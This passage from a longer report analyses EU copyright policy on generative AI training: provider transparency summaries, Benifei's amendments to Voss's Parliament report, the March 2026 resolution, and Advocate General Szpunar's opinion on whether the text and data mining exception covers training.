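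More summaries appeared as enforcement approached, and by 7 August 2026 the researchers' group at Trinity College Dublin had found 39. Typical grades were C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not identify the release, and some providers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. The poetry publisher could not have found its website listed in any of these summaries, even if it had ranked in the top 10%, and it would often have lacked the details needed to check elsewhere.

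Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the recipients included companies that had published no summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. If a company does not respond, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine.

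By early December 2026 the AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries. In August the group had found a summary from only one Chinese company, MiniMax, but the tracker now also included DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. Smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias, still received most of the best grades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received a C and a D+. In a preliminary count, the group could not find summaries for another 46 models, including Google's Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That count may be somewhat too high, since a provider can sometimes use one summary for several closely related models.

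## Benifei and the debate on copyright reform, 2025 to 2026

Voss, who had complained in February 2025 of a legal gap in the AI Act, then drafted a report for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee on how to fill it. Such a report can only ask the Commission to act, because Parliament cannot propose EU laws. Members responded with 370 amendments, dated 16 September 2025. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025) shows them beside Voss's draft.

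Benifei signed about 70 of the amendments. Most list Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat, first, with Benifei among several colleagues who joined him. Benifei is listed first on six, which are probably the best guide to his priorities. The Greens tabled amendments on behalf of their whole group, but these Social Democrats signed as individual members.

Co-signing an amendment is fairly weak evidence of what one member thinks. For example, the Romanian Social Democrat Victor Negrescu co-signed an amendment that removed Voss's itemised list of works used in training, but he also tabled an amendment on his own that kept the list.

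### The law or its implementation

In his draft, Voss called the AI Act's reference to the Copyright Directive "inadequate". In amendment 69, Wölken, Benifei and their co-signatories instead blamed the implementation of the TDM exception and of the related provisions in the AI Act. This fits Benifei's earlier defence of the Act as a strong text. If the fault lies in implementation rather than in the law itself, better opt-out tools and a stricter AI Office might be enough without a new law.

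The signatories still thought the existing system worked badly. In amendment 47, they called opt-outs "often impractical" and said that opt-outs might not cover every relevant act of mining and lacked the transparency needed to enforce them.

In amendment 369, one of the six he led, Benifei argued that machine-readable opt-outs depend on crawlers identifying themselves honestly. He added that the different signals do not work well together and make it hard for a publisher to refuse AI training while still appearing in search results. He wanted the Commission to support work on a common signal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet.

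Voss proposed a central register of opt-outs, possibly run by the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO). Wölken, Benifei and others also accepted federated or sector-specific registers, and in amendment 134 they wanted the registers to list each work whose owner had opted out. An intermediary linked to the registers would tell rightsholders when companies used their works, arbitrate disputes and help rightsholders obtain licence fees (amendment 156).

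With such a register, a company could check copies of a novel that other people have uploaded, which a robots.txt file on the novelist's own website does not cover. The disadvantage is that rightsholders would have to register their works. A novelist with five books could do this easily, but a photographer with 50,000 pictures would need software or an agency.

The signatories took two approaches to training outside Europe. In amendment 92, they wanted EU copyright rules to apply to every provider in the European market, wherever the copying took place. They were more cautious in amendment 212, which replaces Voss's call to adapt the territorial principle with a requirement that providers have a policy for honouring opt-outs wherever they train. The second approach is easier to defend because it only sets a condition for selling in Europe.

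### Less than an itemised list

Voss wanted companies to publish an itemised list of every protected work they had used. In amendment 146, the Social Democrats removed the list and asked for transparency "to the maximum extent technologically feasible". Under the amendment, rightsholders should be able to assess whether a company had used their work, with information such as the work's source, the date and time it was collected and used, and the legal basis for using it.

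This would still have given rightsholders far more information than the Commission's template does. The small poetry publisher whose website falls outside the top 10% of domains could have looked up its site, compared the collection date with the date of its opt-out, and seen whether the company was relying on the TDM exception or a licence, all without a separate entry for each poem. The word "feasible" weakens the proposal, though. A crawler can easily record an address and a time, but a company that buys a dataset may not know where every item came from, and it could use that ignorance as an excuse.

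The signatories also softened Voss's main request on transparency. He had asked the Commission for "full, actionable transparency", and in amendment 326 they asked for additional rules "as necessary". But they added that companies must not misuse trade secrets to avoid legitimate disclosure, and that the AI Office should amend its template to require more detail.

### Presumptions and payment

Voss proposed an irrebuttable presumption against companies that failed to meet their transparency obligations. Wölken, Benifei and their colleagues made it rebuttable in amendments 174 and 338.

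If the poetry publisher sues a company that has not disclosed its sources properly, Voss's version requires the court to assume that the company trained on the poems, even if its records prove that it removed them beforehand. The Social Democrats' version lets the company rebut that assumption with those records. Both versions help the publisher, but the Social Democrats' version is fairer and gives companies a reason to keep good records.

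Amendment 338 would go further by also requiring a company to demonstrate full compliance with copyright rules if it did not agree to license works through the relevant collective agreements. Under these agreements, one organisation grants licences for many rightsholders at once, which can help small publishers that no AI company would negotiate with individually.

The signatories recommended separate agreements for sectors such as news, music and books as the default way to license works for training. They described participation as voluntary for both sides (amendment 306), but an AI company that refused would face the presumption, and as a last resort a third party might set the price (amendment 307).

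Voss had asked the Commission to impose an immediate payment obligation on providers until the law changed. Benifei and his colleagues deleted this paragraph in amendment 250. The Swedish conservative Jörgen Warborn, who opposed most of Voss's new rules, also deleted it. The Social Democrats called several times for fair remuneration, but wanted it to come through collective licensing. They also stressed that a new licence should not excuse earlier unauthorised use.

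Benifei also returned to compensation, which he had raised on the radio in 2023. In amendment 367 he regretted that the Commission had withdrawn the AI Liability Directive, a proposal for common rules on claims for harm caused by AI. He noted that the AI Act creates no civil remedies and that the Product Liability Directive excludes pure economic loss, the kind an author suffers when a company takes a work without paying for a licence. He wanted a revised proposal with duties to disclose evidence and rebuttable presumptions. Such rules would supply much of what his 2023 argument lacked.

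### Benifei's criticism of the template

Benifei did not comment publicly when the Commission published the template in July 2025, but in amendment 361 he and seven co-signatories expressed "disappointment" with it. They said it did not let rightsholders check whether a company had used their work or pursue an effective remedy. They also objected to its reliance on narrative descriptions, its partial list of domains and its "broad trade secret exemptions".

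Members from other groups made similar complaints. The Italian member Mario Mantovani called the template "highly insufficient" in amendment 64, and Laurence Farreng and three other members wrote in amendment 149 that it did not guarantee adequate transparency.

Benifei's main objection is sound, as the poetry publisher's case shows, but two details in the amendment are wrong. It refers to the "top percentile" of domains, which would be 1%, but large companies must list the top 10%. It also makes the same mistake about trade secrets that the journalists' federation made in July.

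In amendment 359, Benifei and his co-signatories expressed "deep concern" at the opacity of the process by which the Commission had produced the code of practice and the template, and at the insufficient consultation of rightsholders. They also regretted the disproportionate influence of a narrow set of stakeholders. Two months earlier, he and McNamara had said that the drafting of the code balanced industry's concerns against civil society's demands. The template came out after that statement, which explains part of the change, but amendment 359 also covers the code, so the two judgements are hard to reconcile.

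His view of the code's content had changed less. In amendment 363, he welcomed the "direction of travel" in the copyright chapter but noted its shortcomings. He asked the AI Office to enforce the commitments robustly and urged signatories to handle complaints within a fixed time. In amendment 365, he asked the AI Office and the EUIPO to issue joint guidance, especially for small companies.

### What Parliament adopted in March 2026

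The European Parliament adopted its resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, on 10 March 2026. The table compares the final text with Voss's draft and the amendments that Benifei signed.

| Issue | Voss's draft | Amendments Benifei signed | Resolution of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main fault | The AI Act's reference to the Copyright Directive | Implementation of the TDM exception and related AI Act rules | Current copyright law is insufficient for licensing works to AI companies |
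| Disclosure | Itemised list of protected works | As much as technically feasible, including source, date and legal basis | Itemised list of protected works |
| If disclosure is incomplete | Irrebuttable presumption | Rebuttable presumption | Rebuttable presumption |
| Payment | Immediate obligation | Voluntary collective licences as the default | Voluntary collective licences where appropriate; the Commission to examine payment for past use |
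| Opt-outs | Central register | Central, federated or sectoral registers | The Commission to assess new tools, with the EUIPO as intermediary |
| Template | No specific request | Require more detail | Improve it with providers and other stakeholders, and update it regularly |

Parliament kept the description of opt-outs as "often impractical" and Benifei's qualified welcome for the code's copyright chapter. It also adopted his idea that the code and template should be "living documents" with regular updates, and added that they should be revised. It left out his disappointment with the template and his complaint about the consultation. The request to keep working with providers to improve the template follows a milder amendment by the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski. The resolution does not call for a revised AI Liability Directive or for a third party to set licence prices.

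Some of the adopted text that matches Benifei's amendments may have come from others. The Greens, for instance, had also proposed a rebuttable presumption. The text does not record how individual members voted, so it does not show whether he supported the final compromise.

Parliament went further on disclosure than Benifei and his co-signatories had asked. But it limited the itemised list to "copyright-protected content", which brought back the problem of deciding what is protected. Negotiators had removed that problem from the AI Act in December 2023. Voss's amendment 140 would have avoided it by making companies list all training content, protected or not.

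Parliament partly answered the objection about trade secrets by proposing that companies give their documentation to a trusted intermediary such as the EUIPO, which could notify rightsholders without publishing everything. Parliament also took the position that information about which third-party content a company used is not a trade secret under EU law, although elsewhere in the resolution it asked for a balance between transparency and protecting confidential business information.

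The presumption would apply to any company that had not met the transparency obligations in the resolution, which include the itemised list. Even a company that completed the Commission's template perfectly would fall short and would have to prove that it had not used a work. Under the Social Democrats' version, the presumption would have depended on the company's actual obligations and its willingness to license.

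Parliament considers that "lawful access" excludes pirated copies. On that reading, a developer could not rely on the text and data mining exception to train on a novel uploaded to a file-sharing site. Parliament also wants EU copyright law to apply to all models on the European market, wherever they were trained, and wants models that do not comply barred from that market. Neither position binds a court or the Commission. Parliament asked the Commission to assess the existing rules urgently, before its planned review of the Copyright Directive, and "without presupposing the need for legislative revision".

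### Does the TDM exception cover training?

The resolution calls for clarification of the conditions for training generative models, but does not settle the most important legal question, which is whether the TDM exception already covers that training. If the exception does not cover it, better opt-outs become much less important, because developers will usually need a licence anyway.

Voss's draft stated that lawmakers had "neither drafted nor intended" the exception to regulate AI training. Benifei and his co-signatories deleted that statement in amendment 105. Wölken and four colleagues went further in amendment 289, writing that the exception does cover generative AI. Benifei did not sign amendment 289, but this does not show that he disagreed, since amendment 369, which he led, treats the opt-out from the exception as a tool for refusing AI training.

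There are good arguments that the text and data mining exception applies to AI training. The Copyright Directive defines mining to include finding patterns and correlations, and a language model learns statistical relationships between words. Złotowski pointed out that the AI Act refers to the exception in its rules for general-purpose models, which Benifei helped negotiate. The duty to honour opt-outs would make little sense if the exception never applied to training.

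Tim Dornis, a law professor, and Sebastian Stober, a computer scientist, took the opposite view in a 2024 study that Voss wanted Parliament to cite. They argued that mining extracts the information in a work, whereas generative training also exploits the author's expression of it. In Parliament's own 2025 study, the legal scholar Nicola Lucchi likewise found a mismatch between the mining exceptions and how companies train generative models. The final resolution cites Lucchi's study but not the one by Dornis and Stober.

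Opponents also rely on the three-step test, a limit on copyright exceptions in EU and international law. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightsholder's legitimate interests. Voss argued in amendment 110 that applying the exception to generative AI would fail this test. The concern is that, unlike a search for statistical trends in novels or news articles, a model trained on them may produce text that competes with the originals.

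Dornis and Stober identify a real difference between generative AI and older forms of text and data mining, but the Directive's definition is broad enough to include both. The three-step test is the harder obstacle. The opt-out helps to meet it by letting rightsholders reserve their works and sell licences, but only if opt-outs work in practice, which Parliament and Benifei both doubted.

### The Szpunar opinion

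The Court of Justice had an opportunity to settle the question in *Like Company*. The company, which runs Hungarian news and information websites, sued Google over the alleged use of its articles to train the models behind Gemini and over the answers Gemini gave users between June 2023 and May 2024. A court in Budapest referred four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers.

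Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court on 3 November 2026 not to answer the questions on training because he considered them hypothetical, and the Court does not normally answer hypothetical questions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he said there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. The company was also relying on press publishers' special right over the online use of their publications, and in his view training a model is not an online use.

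Szpunar discusses training anyway, to assist the Court, but warns that some of his views are provisional. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he accepts that training involves reproducing protected works. He then interprets the TDM exception by its wording, context and purpose, and concludes that the three-step test "does not call for a different interpretation". He sees training as a special case that does not conflict with normal exploitation or unreasonably harm rightsholders. Since the three-step test can only restrict an exception, this reasoning implies that the TDM exception covers training.

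His view therefore favours AI companies on the point where Voss, Dornis and Stober favour authors. It also supports the approach of most amendments Benifei signed, which was to make the opt-out work. But an advocate general's opinion does not bind the Court. The judges could answer the questions on training and disagree with him, or follow his advice and leave the matter undecided. Two more Hungarian cases on generative AI and copyright are pending, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, and could let the Court rule on the matter later if they raise the same issue.

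Szpunar was less favourable to Google on Gemini's answers. When a user asks a question, Gemini can search the web and write a reply using the pages it finds, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. He thinks this can infringe press publishers' rights if the wording of their articles is systematically recognisable in the answers, to the point where users no longer need the originals. Those rights don't cover facts, so an answer that reports the dolphin plan in different words could be lawful.

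The AI Act's training data summary would not help a publisher detect the use of its content for retrieval, because the summary covers only the content used to train a model. Voss, Wölken, Benifei and their co-signatories wanted transparency rules for retrieval as well. Parliament's resolution accordingly calls for crawlers to identify themselves to websites and for AI companies to keep detailed records of what they collect.
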